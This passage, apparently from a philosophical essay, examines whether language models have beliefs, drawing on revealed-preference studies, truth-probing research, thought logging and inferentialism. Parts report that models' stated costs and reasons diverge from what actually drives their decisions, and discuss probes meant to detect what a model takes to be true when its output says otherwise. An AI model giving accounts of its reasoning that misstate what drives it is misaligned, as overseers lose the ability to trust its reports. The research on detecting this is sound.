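If we accept the stated probabilities as credences, we can infer a model's losses from its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this for the same models and similar diagnosis tasks. They treated each model as having three unknown losses, for a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral. They assumed that the probability that a model chooses an act is proportional to exp(−expected loss), so it usually picks the best act but sometimes a slightly worse one. They then found the losses that made its decisions most probable. Only the ratios between the losses are meaningful, because their scale is arbitrary.

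The researchers also asked the models what costs they would use. The table gives the percentage of decisions that were optimal under each set of costs.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Costs fitted after the prompt included its own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 82.2 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 74.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 61.3 | 85.0 |
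| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2 | 73.1 | 94.5 |

The fitted costs had an advantage, since the researchers chose them to match these decisions. A model that almost always deferred, as some did on some tasks, is also easy to fit by setting the cost of deferral near zero. Still, three numbers can't be adjusted to fit hundreds of varied decisions, and the gap for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning is very large, so its account of its own priorities was a poor guide to what it did.

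The last column is harder to explain. The researchers added to the prompt a probability that the model had already given for the same patient. This should have added no information, yet the model deferred less, as though it had become more averse to deferring. One explanation is that seeing a number changed the model's preferences. Another is that its earlier decisions had not depended on that probability. The fitting method can detect only the first kind of change, because it treats the stated probability as the model's belief and attributes everything else to its preferences.

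Supplying the correct probability had a similar effect. If it had changed only the model's beliefs, the researchers could have kept each model's costs fixed and still predicted how much it would benefit. But the predictions they made this way had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual benefits. When they let the costs change too, the correlation rose to 0.75, although they had fitted the new costs to the same decisions whose benefits they were predicting.

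Yamin and colleagues checked whether errors in the stated probabilities could have distorted their results. Random errors that shifted the probabilities by about 10 per cent on average changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5 per cent. A systematic difference would matter far more. If the model's real odds were always four times its stated odds, and the method gave a ratio of eight, the model would actually be treating a missed case as only twice as bad as a false alarm.

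### The reason a model gives

A model can also be asked which consideration decided its choice. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) compared models' answers to this question with the consideration that best explained the choice. They had models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option scored low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. After each choice, they asked the model which attribute had mattered most.

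Freedman and Toni used each model's choices on 400 problems per theme to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute. In an invented example, the weights are 1 for efficacy, 0.8 for safety, and 0.5 each for adherence and durability. Drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy and two levels better on safety, but one level worse on adherence and durability. The total in favour of A is 1 + 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.6, and a logistic formula converts this to a probability of about 0.83 that the model will choose A. Safety contributes most to the total, so Freedman and Toni would count it as the *driver* of the choice.

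The test used 100 new problems per theme and four families of model, with and without extended reasoning. The estimated weights predicted 80.4 per cent of the choices, but the attribute the model named was the driver only 61.0 per cent of the time. In the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest, the model named something other than the driver 42 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent where one attribute was clearly ahead. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, so they were not choosing attributes at random.

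Freedman and Toni also looked at 314 cases where the driver differed from the attribute the model had named, and removed one or the other from the description. The model's choice changed in 59.2 per cent of cases when they removed the driver, and in 36.0 per cent when they removed the named attribute. This is good evidence that the estimated weights reveal something the model's own explanation leaves out. Like the introspection experiments, this test changes a possible cause instead of relying on how plausible the model's report sounds.

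Some of the mismatches may come from the question, because "most important" can mean two things. In the drug example, efficacy carries the most weight in the model's choices in general, but safety made the bigger difference between these two drugs. A model that named efficacy would be right in the first sense.

The weights also mix belief with desire. The prompt told the models to choose the drug that would most improve patients' health over five years. If a model adopted that goal, a heavy weight on safety would show that it believes safety matters a lot for health. But the model might instead value safety for its own sake and have no particular view about how it affects health. Freedman and Toni claim only that the models behave as if guided by local priorities, which they call a weak form of "superficial belief". That caution seems right, since the experiment doesn't distinguish between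 the two explanations.

### Whether "belief" is the right word

Jessica Hullman's *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* imagines a speaker trying to present research of this kind. The audience objects to "beliefs", so the speaker offers "subjective distributions", then "belief-like representation", and eventually "pseudo-probability vectors". The objections continue, and the moderator ends the talk when the speaker has only begun to give the results. Replying to comments, Hullman explains that "belief distribution" is the conventional term for the probabilities an agent gives in a decision problem, and that nobody minds when theorists apply it to idealised agents. She doesn't think this justifies using the word for anything a model professes to believe, and she calls the choice of terms "messy either way". One commenter replied that "belief" implies consciousness and encourages people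 to think of a model as a person.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that most researchers who call a model confident mean it literally. If they meant it only as shorthand, they could avoid the argument. The claim that a model is 75 per cent confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* is about a film, so it can't just mean that the model gives some token a probability of 0.75. Researchers also mean more than that they have extracted a useful number. Many want to train honest models and worry that a model could give well-calibrated probabilities merely by imitating a careful person. That worry makes sense only if the model's real confidence could differ from what it states.

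This account of what researchers mean is convincing, but those researchers could all be mistaken. Keeling and Street themselves think it plausible, though unproven, that models have credences. They add that current methods may fail to measure credences even if models have them.

Wilder, a co-author of both diagnosis studies, argues that we can attribute beliefs to a system if doing so helps us predict what it will do from what it knows and wants. Like Davidson and Lewis, he adds a standard for what a rational agent ought to believe, because otherwise odd enough beliefs and preferences could explain any behaviour. He thinks strong models come close enough to that standard in simple tasks to count as having beliefs. This is a reasonable use of the word "belief" for predicting decisions, and anyone who finds it too strong could say "quasi-belief" without changing the results.

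The meaning of "credence" matters more. Keeling and Street distinguish a *mentalist* view, on which credences are real states that help cause behaviour, from a view common in economics, on which they are constructs that a theorist derives from choices. The cautious and suspicious assistants would make all the same choices. On the economists' view, no fact about the assistant makes one description right and the other wrong, and assuming state-independence is a way of picking one. On the mentalist view, the assistant might really have a credence of 0.2 rather than 0.5, even though no choice it could make would show this.

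## What a model's internal states add

Lewis's interpreter knew every physical fact about Karl, which nobody could know in practice. Engineers who have a copy of a language model come much closer. They can read all its weights and activations, change any of them, and run the model again on the same text. If the clinical assistant really has a credence of 0.2 that Mr Hall has measles, rather than 0.5, something in its weights or activations might show it even though none of its choices could.

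### A log of attitudes

Davidson's interpreter started from behaviour and Lewis's from physical facts. Chalmers adds a third project, *computational interpretation*, in which the interpreter has to work out a system's propositional attitudes from facts about its computation. For a neural network, these facts are its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. The interpreter may also need facts about the network's surroundings.

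Chalmers's goal is *thought logging*, which means keeping a running record of a system's attitudes. His example is a chess program. The log shows that it has the goal of winning, judges with a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it. For the clinical assistant, part of a log might look like this:

- Goal: no patient on the ward catches an infection.
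- Judgement (credence 0.2): Mr Hall has measles.
- Judgement (credence 0.9): if he has measles, he will infect other patients.
- Action: recommend isolating Mr Hall.

No log could list all of a system's attitudes. Someone who believes that Mr Hall has measles is arguably disposed to believe that he has measles or the moon is made of cheese, and the same goes for any other claim placed after "or". Chalmers suggests recording only active judgements, or letting users search for the attitudes that interest them. He would also like a log to show which attitudes were the system's reasons for others.

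Nobody has built a log of an AI system's attitudes, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades. Each entry would specify the kind of attitude, its strength and its content, and an interpreter would have to justify all three from a list of numbers.

### What a state indicates and what it does

Most theories that Chalmers surveys use one or both of two principles to determine a state's content. According to the *information* principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, such as those in which the system evolved or was trained. For example, some neurons represent edges at a certain angle because they fire when such an edge is in view. According to the *use* principle, a state represents whatever the system's later processing and behaviour are directed at when the state is active.

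Researchers often test both when a pattern of activations appears and how it affects the model's output. In 2024, researchers found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that appeared especially when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge or a picture showed it. When they amplified the pattern, Claude kept bringing up the bridge.

Correlation alone would have been weaker evidence. Another pattern was active when Claude was being sycophantic, but, as Chalmers points out, someone can flatter people without having the concept of flattery. The effects of altering a model can also mislead. Kevin Meng and colleagues found activations that were important for a model's answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and they used a related method to alter the model so that it answered "Rome". The altered model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, as if its belief had changed. But later critics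 of the method found that the change worked in only one direction. Given the words "Rome has a tower called", an altered model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower", whereas someone who believed the tower was in Rome would.

The board game Othello provides a good example of underdetermination. Two players take turns placing tiles on a board, one playing black and the other white. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on sequences of moves without showing it the board. They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a property off a model's activations, and these could detect whether there was, for example, a black tile on square e4. When the researchers changed the activations from the pattern for a black tile to the pattern for a white one, the network produced moves that suited a white tile.

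The network might instead represent whether the tile belongs to the player whose turn it is.

| Player to move | Tile on e4 | "The tile on e4 is black" | "The tile on e4 belongs to the player to move" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | True | True |
| Black | White | False | False |
| White | Black | True | False |
| White | White | False | True |

A probe trained only on Black's turns would fit both the colour and ownership interpretations perfectly. Changing the activations on those turns would not distinguish them either, since turning a black tile white also gives it to the other player. Researchers could instead learn how to make this change on Black's turns, then apply it to a black tile on one of White's turns. If the state represents colour, the network should now move as though the tile were white. If it represents ownership, the network should still treat the tile as black, because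 it already belongs to White's opponent.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, note that the two ways of classifying the tiles give very different results, and take this as a warning that researchers may find only the concepts they brought with them. The warning is fair, but the difference in results also shows that experiments on a model's internals can sometimes tell those concepts apart.

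### Probes for truth

A probe for belief would have to work on any subject. Researchers have looked for one by giving a model true and false statements and training a probe to tell them apart using only the model's activations. If the model internally represents statements as true or false, and the probe detects that representation, the probe could show what the model takes to be true even when its output says otherwise.

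Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained such probes on 6,084 statements about six subjects, including animals, cities and chemical elements. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, with good results. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reproduced this success with another model, LLaMA 30b, in *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. They then changed statements such as "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six probes they tested on these negated statements did worse than chance.

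Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on the original versions of the test statements, together with 550 negated statements about companies, but the probes still did poorly on negated scientific facts. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) report in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that adding negations to a set of common facts reduced accuracy from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had found something that correlated with truth in the original statements but not in the negated ones.

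### Looking for truth without labels

Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that does not need anyone to label statements as true or false. *Contrast-consistent search*, or CCS, uses pairs made up of a statement, x+, and its negation, x−. A probe gives each of them a number between 0 and 1, p(x+) and p(x−), which is supposed to be the probability that it is true. Training then reduces the average of this loss over all the pairs:

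[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The first term penalises the probe if the two numbers do not add up to 1. A probe could avoid that penalty by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises it unless one of the numbers is close to 0. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, 0.6 and 0.4 a loss of 0.16, and 0.99 and 0.01 a loss of 0.0001. The probe therefore learns to give extreme outputs regardless of how confident the model is. At best, CCS could reveal which statements a model believes, but not its credences.

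The formula contains no term for truth. Suppose one member of each pair has some feature that the other lacks, and let *h* be 1 if x+ has it and 0 if x− does. If a probe detects this feature, then p(x+) = *h* and p(x−) = 1 − *h*. The first term is [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0. The second is also 0, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0. The loss is therefore at its minimum, whatever the feature is.

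Truth is one such feature, and being what most people would say is another. Suppose most people wrongly think that antibiotics cure measles. A probe for truth gives "Antibiotics cure measles" a 0 and its negation a 1, while a probe for popular opinion does the reverse. Both probes have zero loss. For *n* pairs, there are 2ⁿ sets of answers with zero loss, and only one marks every true statement as true. Herrmann and Levinstein note that Farquhar and colleagues made a similar argument against the method in 2023.

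A probe can detect only features that the activations make available, so CCS might still have picked out truth in practice. Burns and colleagues reported accuracy above 80 per cent on many sets of statements, and CCS did slightly better than the models' own answers. But in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests on LLaMA 30b, simple probes had a loss of only 0.002 to 0.004 and an accuracy of 53 to 56 per cent, where the worst possible score is 50. A probe that tracks whether a sentence contains "not" can also have no loss, and at two layers slightly more complex probes had learned to tell statements from their negations, even though the researchers had adjusted the activations to hide that difference.

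Levinstein and Herrmann tested only layers near the end of the model, and one reader of their post suggested that middle layers would have been better to test. The choice of layers might explain the low accuracy, but the algebra applies to any layer.

### What later probes repaired

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) acknowledged that earlier probes had failed in basic ways and tried again with cleaner sets of simple statements. According to Friedman and Duede's summary, they found that large enough models represent truth along a line in the space of possible activations, and that changing the activations can make a model treat a true statement as false. But the line seemed to point in different directions for ordinary and negated statements, even when both were about cities.

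Later work by Bürger and colleagues, which Friedman and Duede also describe, explains this with two directions. One is a general direction for truth, and the other depends on both truth and whether the statement is negated. An invented example shows how this could have misled the earlier probes.

| Statement | Position along the general direction | Position along the negation-sensitive direction | Sum |
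|---|---|---|---|
| True, without "not" | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| False, without "not" | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| True, with "not" | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| False, with "not" | −1 | 2 | 1 |

If a probe is trained on only the first two rows, it can add the two positions and classify a statement as true whenever the sum is positive. It will then get every negated statement wrong. A probe trained on all four rows has to rely on the general direction, and it gets every statement right.

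So the failure with negation was a fault in the probes and did not show that models lack a representation of truth. Bürger and colleagues report that the general direction also works on new topics. But negation was easy to notice and rule out as a rival interpretation, because anyone can see whether a sentence contains "not".

### Four requirements for a belief

A direction in a model's internal states may separate true statements from false ones without the model using it as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for belief, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

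The first is *accuracy*, meaning that the representation should mostly be right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer. This is a form of charity, which Herrmann and Levinstein compare to starting an interpretation with beliefs about whether it is raining rather than beliefs about monetary policy. They ask for true beliefs, where Lewis would have asked for reasonable ones, because they think truth is easier to test and better explains why a model succeeds.

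*Coherence* requires the representation to be consistent with logic and probability, and to give the same result when a sentence is reworded. If the assistant represents "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "The dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be either even or odd. The problem with CCS shows that coherence is not enough.

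*Uniformity* requires that the same way of reading the activations work across different subjects. Without it, an interpreter could learn nothing about diseases from a probe trained on cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the requirement is partly for our convenience, since a model could represent truth differently for each subject. An interpreter would then have to know where to look for every new belief.

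The last requirement is *use*, which means that the model has to rely on the representation to produce its output, as a person relies on a belief. If researchers change the representation from true to false, the model's performance should get worse. This is difficult to test in general, because the effects of a belief depend on what the believer wants. A model that wanted to inform a doctor and a model that wanted to deceive her would both benefit from knowing that Mr Hall had measles, but they would tell her different things.

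Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four requirements. They trained simple probes on the main stream of activations and on single *attention heads*, the components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Large models were highly sensitive to truth, and shifting the activations along a probe's direction reliably changed the models' behavior. Probes trained on varied subjects found directions that worked across those subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, which identifies a belief by the role it plays.

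This goes well beyond the earlier probes because it shows an effect on behaviour as well as a correlation. But the weak coherence matters because an interpreter needs the assistant's attitudes to fit together before she can say what any of them is about. A state that changed when someone reworded a sentence might also be tracking the wording.

### Truth, expert opinion and the next word

Friedman and Duede object that a probe for truth may detect something else, such as "being widely believed by experts". Researchers can separate truth from popular opinion by including common myths among the test statements. Expert opinion is harder to separate from truth, because researchers label as true the statements they accept themselves, and on scientific questions they mostly accept what experts say. They can't include a truth that all experts currently reject, because they don't know of any.

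The problem is less serious for the clinical assistant, because hospitals have records of patients whom specialists misdiagnosed and whose real illness a laboratory later identified. Researchers could give the assistant the original notes on these patients. If its internal state matches the laboratory results rather than the specialists' diagnoses, the state is not just a prediction of what a specialist would say. This test would also help to distinguish the honest reporter from the one that predicts the doctor, which training on answers alone could not do. It would work only for mistakes that the notes gave the assistant a chance to avoid.

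Another rival interpretation is that the model's internal state concerns only which word comes next. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes a way to test this with artificial sequences. The sequences come from processes that move randomly between hidden states and produce symbols as they go. Someone who sees the symbols can calculate how probable each hidden state is, and the researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state.

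Suppose a machine has two hidden states, A and B. In either state, it is equally likely to print 0 or 1 next, but the symbol after that is always 1 if it started in A and always 0 if it started in B. Knowing the starting state therefore doesn't help an observer predict the next symbol, but it does help them predict the one after. A system that kept track only of the probabilities for the next symbol could not tell the two states apart.

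The researchers trained probes to recover the belief state from the activations of ordinary language models reading such sequences. They fitted each probe on 1,000 positions in a sequence and tested it on 4,000 others. The probes could decode the belief states, and the researchers compared their success with what a model could achieve by tracking only the next symbol. For one process, called Mess3, a linear formula can convert the belief-state probabilities into the next-symbol probabilities and back, so no linear probe could favour either. As expected, the activations for Mess3 showed no advantage for belief states. Examining a model's internal states can therefore rule out a rival interpretation only if that interpretation implies different internal states.

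### Belief, acceptance and other people's beliefs

A log also has to show which attitude the model has toward a claim. Friedman and Duede's main objection is that probes may not be able to distinguish belief from *acceptance*, the philosopher Michael Bratman's term for treating something as settled enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. Until Mr Hall's test results arrive, a doctor might accept that he is contagious while privately doubting it. She keeps him away from other patients, makes her other plans consistent with his being contagious, and could do the same for any other illness. Her acceptance would therefore meet much of what Herrmann and Levinstein require of a belief.

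Friedman and Duede explain that acceptance varies with practical stakes, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts. They doubt that current probes are fine-grained enough to detect this difference, and say that designing the right set of examples would itself be a research task. But researchers could try to test for it by keeping the notes on Mr Hall the same and telling the assistant that a patient with a weak immune system is about to share his room. If the state that seemed to be a belief that Mr Hall has measles became stronger, that would be a reason to call it acceptance. If it stayed the same while the recommendation changed, it would look more like a belief.

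The assistant might also represent what someone else believes. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red." Capable models answer "blue" when asked about Anna and "red" when asked about the world. The researchers trace this to two separable mechanisms, one that holds the colour and one that selects the belief or the reality, depending on the question.

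Steele and colleagues then took the part of the activations that carried the colour for one kind of question and put it into the calculation for the other. In three models with 7 to 14 billion weights, this moved the answer 87 to 95 per cent of the way to the transferred colour. The activations that held "blue" apparently did not record whether it was Anna's belief or the real colour, so a probe that read only those activations would find the content but not the attitude. If the notes said that Mr Hall's wife thought he had measles, a carelessly made log might list her belief as the assistant's.

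Friedman and Duede conclude that research should start with how models behave across many conversations, tools and stakes. They borrow an example from neuroscience, about fish that use electric fields to navigate and hunt. Biologists learned about one response by applying a signal to the whole fish. They had to watch the fish catching prey to discover that narrow signals came from prey and broad ones were attempts at communication. When they then applied narrow signals, they found a brain mechanism that filtered them. The example supports starting with behaviour, but the biologists still had to look inside the fish to find the mechanism.

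### What behaviour cannot rule out

Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, argues that how a system produces its behaviour matters. He uses Ned Block's example of a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible point in every possible conversation. It could talk about measles as well as any doctor, but it would only be looking up its replies. Inspecting the machine's internals would reveal this, but no conversation could, because its designers have already written a reply to every question.

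When a child passes a psychological test, we also know that her brain resembles an adult's and has the same evolutionary history, so we have reason to explain her success as we would an adult's. Grzankowski points out that we have no such background knowledge about a language model, which was also trained on far more text than any child has read. A test that works for children may therefore not work for models.

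He thinks that a system with genuine understanding has to process its symbols partly because of what they mean, and uses Fred Dretske's work to explain how this is possible. Suppose an animal has an internal state that reliably occurs when there is fruit overhead. Reaching up in that state gets the animal fed, so over time the state comes to cause reaching. Dretske held that the state then represents fruit, because it came to cause reaching as a result of indicating fruit. A designer gives the metal strip in a thermostat its function, while training gives the states of a neural network their functions without anyone choosing a meaning for each one.

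This is a good reason to look inside a model and to study how it was trained, but it does not determine exactly what a state represents. The animal's state indicates both fruit and food, and either fact could explain why reaching succeeded. Text-only models add another ambiguity. A state in the clinical assistant may have acquired its function because it indicated measles, or because it indicated that a text was about measles and so helped to predict the next word. Chalmers thinks that language models can represent at least the structure of the world outside language, but he calls the question tricky.

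### Which rival interpretations survive

A 2026 conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, argues that thought logging faces the old problem of indeterminacy. According to interpretivism, having a belief is a matter of being best interpreted as having it. If that is right and several incompatible interpretations are equally good, there is no single correct log, and the log's contents would depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand. The abstract concludes that we have to reject interpretivism or justify constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

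This is right about logs in general, but internal states can still rule out some interpretations. They could exclude the interpretation that "measles" means any rash if the relevant state were active for a patient with early measles and inactive for one with a heat rash. They could also show that the assistant was using a stored list of replies.

The cautious and suspicious assistants are harder to tell apart because they make the same choices. Suppose researchers found a state that became stronger with the evidence for measles but did not change when they told the assistant that missing a case was worse than it had assumed. That would suggest that the state represents a probability and that the assistant represents losses elsewhere. To find out which probability, they could ask the assistant about drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If the same kind of state appeared, with the same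 effects on later calculations, they could check whether its strength for Mr Hall matched its strength for an urn with 20 red balls or one with 50. A match with 20 would be some evidence that the assistant is the cautious one.

Comparing two states in the model doesn't require taking a probe's output at face value. Levinstein and Herrmann warn that a probe's numbers are not the model's credences, because only the probe was penalised for those probabilities in training. An interpreter could still insist that the same state means 0.2 for urns and 0.5 for measles, but she would have to explain why one state with the same effects should mean two things.

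The same reasoning counts against a twisted interpretation like Sally's. Suppose an assistant uses the same state when it plans for the recovery of patients it will hear about again and patients it won't. A twisted interpreter has to say that the state represents recovery for the first group and getting worse for the second, although the calculation is the same for both. This objection is better than calling her interpretation odd, because it points to something in the assistant. It still relies on a rule that a state used in one way has one content. That rule is a reasonable constraint of the kind called for in the abstract, but nobody could find it by examining the activations.

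If externalism is right, internal states alone also can't determine what the assistant means by "water". Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter facts about the system's surroundings. If she doesn't have those facts, she could write "the clear liquid around here" in the log. That description is usually enough to explain what the system does.

Even a complete record of a model's computation doesn't rule out permuted interpretations of what its parts refer to. Jiahai Feng and colleagues have built probes that detect a name and a country separately, then check whether the model has joined them, to read off propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". This shows that the representation has parts. But someone who permutes the diseases can still take the part labelled "measles" to refer to mumps and reinterpret every other part to match. The whole state is then true of exactly the same patients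 as before, so it carries the same information about them and has the same uses.

If a part refers to whatever normally causes it, the permuted interpretation is wrong, because cases of measles, not mumps, lead the assistant to use that part. But evidence for this theory of reference would have to come from elsewhere, because the two interpretations agree about every activation and every effect. They also agree about whether Mr Hall has measles, so a log that recorded only each belief's truth conditions would have the same entries under either interpretation.

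## Meaning as a place in a web of inferences

Interpreting the clinical assistant's word "measles" as referring to mumps does not change how the assistant reasons. It still infers "He will get a rash" from "He has measles", and not "His salivary glands will swell". *Inferentialists* think this reasoning gives the word its meaning. On their view, we should translate the assistant's "measles" as whichever of our words has the same *inferential role*, which consists of the inferences to and from sentences containing the word. Our word "mumps" has a different role, so it would be a bad translation.

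Many philosophers start with what words refer to, use that to explain when sentences are true, and then explain a good inference as one that never leads from truth to falsehood. Inferentialists start with good inferences and try to explain truth and reference in terms of them.

### Part of the role of "measles"

Here is a small part of the role that "Mr Hall has measles" has for a doctor:

- It is supported by a fever, a cough and a rash that began on his face, or by a laboratory's finding the virus in a throat swab.
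- It follows that a virus is making him ill, that antibiotics will not cure the disease, and that he may infect people who are not immune.
- It rules out that he has no infection, and that his only illness is a heat rash.

The any-rash reading gives the sentence a very different role. A heat rash would then support it, and nothing about viruses would follow.

These inferences depend on what their non-logical words mean, not just on their logical form. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars called such inferences *material*. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) uses his example of inferring "A is a fruit" from "A is an apple". Sellars thought this inference was good without the premise a logician might add, "All apples are fruit". Robert Brandom, building on Sellars, adds that words like "if" and "all" let us explicitly state inferences we have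 already learned to make. A material inference can also fail when we learn more. For example, if Mr Hall's rash appeared two weeks ago, he probably can't infect anyone now.

A doctor also applies the word "measles" when she sees a rash, without inferring it from another sentence. Brandom's *strong inferentialism* counts such observations as part of a word's role, while *hyper-inferentialism* counts only inferences between sentences. Arai and Tsugawa say text-only models may fit hyper-inferentialism but not strong inferentialism. An assistant that receives photographs of rashes would come closer to fitting Brandom's view.

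### What a system infers and what it ought to infer

Gilbert Harman and Ned Block developed a version of the view in which a word's role consists of the inferences a system is disposed to make with it. For Sellars and Brandom, the role consists of the inferences a speaker is answerable for when she uses the word, whether or not she makes them.

Suppose the assistant regularly concludes that antibiotics will cure Mr Hall's measles. On the first version, this inference is part of the role "measles" has for the assistant, so it is some evidence that the assistant means something slightly different by the word than we do. On the second, the assistant is using the word with our meaning and has made a mistake.

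Brandom objects that an account based on what speakers regularly do cannot explain the difference between what they do and what they ought to do. A defender of Harman and Block could count only the inferences a system makes in good conditions, but would then have to say what makes conditions good without assuming which inferences are correct.

The two versions also require different evidence. An interpreter has to study the assistant to discover its dispositions, but to discover which inferences it is answerable for, she has to study the people who use the word and hold one another to those inferences.

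### Keeping score

Brandom's *Reasoning and Representing* presents a minimal model of conversation in which people assert and deny things, challenge one another, and defend what they have said. Someone who asserts a claim takes on a *commitment* to it and to what follows from it. She is *entitled* to the claim if she has adequate reasons for it or nobody has given her cause to defend it. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one takes away entitlement to the other. Brandom describes each person as a *scorekeeper* who tracks everyone's commitments and entitlements.

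Suppose a doctor keeps score while she discusses Mr Hall with the assistant.

| What happens | The assistant's commitments, on the doctor's score | Is it entitled to the diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant says that Mr Hall has measles | He has measles, has a viral infection and may infect others | Yes, unless someone challenges it |
| The doctor objects that his blood test was negative | As before | Not until it answers |
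| The assistant replies that a nurse took the blood on the first day of the rash, when the test often misses measles | As before, and a later test will probably be positive | Yes |
| The doctor says that a test a week later was also negative | As before | No |
| The assistant withdraws the diagnosis | The first test was too early to be reliable | It no longer claims to be |

The doctor also counts the assistant as committed to things it has never considered. If she knows that Mr Hall spent the morning in the children's ward, she will take the diagnosis to imply that he may have infected children there. A nurse who knows that the second blood sample came from another patient will keep a different score and count the assistant as still entitled to its diagnosis. Brandom's account includes no official scorekeeper to settle such differences.

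An interpreter therefore can't read the score as a list of what the assistant has in mind. If someone asked it which wards needed a warning, it would not mention the children's ward, because nobody had told it that Mr Hall was there. The score records what the assistant would have to defend or give up if the doctor raised it.

### The case from conceptual role

The first version of inferentialism is easier to apply to language models because it doesn't require them to be answerable for anything. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that meaning arises from the relations between a system's internal states, so models probably capture important aspects of it. They are replying to the claim that a model trained only on text can't have meanings because nothing connects its words to objects.

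Many human concepts have little direct connection to perception. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates Piantadosi and Hill's view with *justice*, *prime number* and *quark*, whose relations to other concepts a model can learn from text. *Prime number* is the most convincing example. *Quark* is less convincing because, although nobody has seen a quark, physicists connect the word to detector readings they can see, and a text-only model has that connection only through what physicists have written.

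Piantadosi and Hill conclude that an investigator has to examine how a model's internal states relate to each other to determine what it means, and can't determine this from its architecture, training data or training goal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example of a circuit that follows the rules for "and" is less of a threat to this view if meaning requires a large web of related states, which the circuit lacks. But proponents still have to specify how large the web must be.

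### Human feedback as correction

Arai and Tsugawa apply Brandom's version of this idea to language models. Programmers gave older AI systems explicit rules of logic, whereas a language model learns from text both that apples are fruit and how to use "if". This fits Brandom's view that logic develops out of material inference.

His version also needs norms, which Arai and Tsugawa find in training on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the *reward model*, to score answers. For each pair, training reduces this loss:

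−ln σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))

Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score for answer *y* to prompt *x*, *y*₁ is the answer the person preferred, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The loss is about 0.31 if the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other, and about 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Arai and Tsugawa compare negative feedback to the sanctions that, according to Brandom, communities use to enforce their norms.

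The comparison is loose. When the doctor challenges the diagnosis, she objects to a particular claim and expects a reason for it. The formula includes only the fact that someone preferred one whole answer to another. That person may have disliked the other answer's false diagnosis, its lack of a reason or its tone.

Arai and Tsugawa go further and propose a *consensus theory* of truth for models, on which truth is established in the interaction between a model and people. This gives the wrong result for the man with early measles. A doctor who overlooks the signs will approve the answer that the man doesn't have measles, but the man will still infect people in the waiting room. Brandom tries to avoid this kind of relativism by distinguishing what people treat as correct from what is correct, so an inferentialist about meaning doesn't have to accept the consensus theory.

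Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a different problem for inferentialists in 1991. People understand new phrases because they know what the parts mean. But someone might infer "It is dangerous" from "It is a brown cow", even though nothing in the separate roles of "brown" and "cow" produces that inference. The inference therefore seems to depend on facts about brown cows and not on meaning. Arai and Tsugawa reply that the objection assumes a sharp line between truths of meaning and truths of fact, which Quine rejected and which training text does not mark. They are right about the assumption, but they still need to explain how a model understands combinations it has never encountered, as Evans required of anyone defending the rabbit-part manual.

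Arai and Tsugawa also acknowledge a mismatch between Brandom's inferences, which connect whole propositions, and a model's calculations, which use continuous numbers. This mismatch matters more for Piantadosi and Hill, who locate meaning in internal states, than for a scorekeeper, who only needs to track the model's assertions, if it makes any.

### Whether a model commits itself to anything

Sellars called the practice of giving and asking for reasons "the logical space of reasons". *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* argues that language models do not understand language because they do not take part in this practice. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, supports this conclusion and extends it to assertion.

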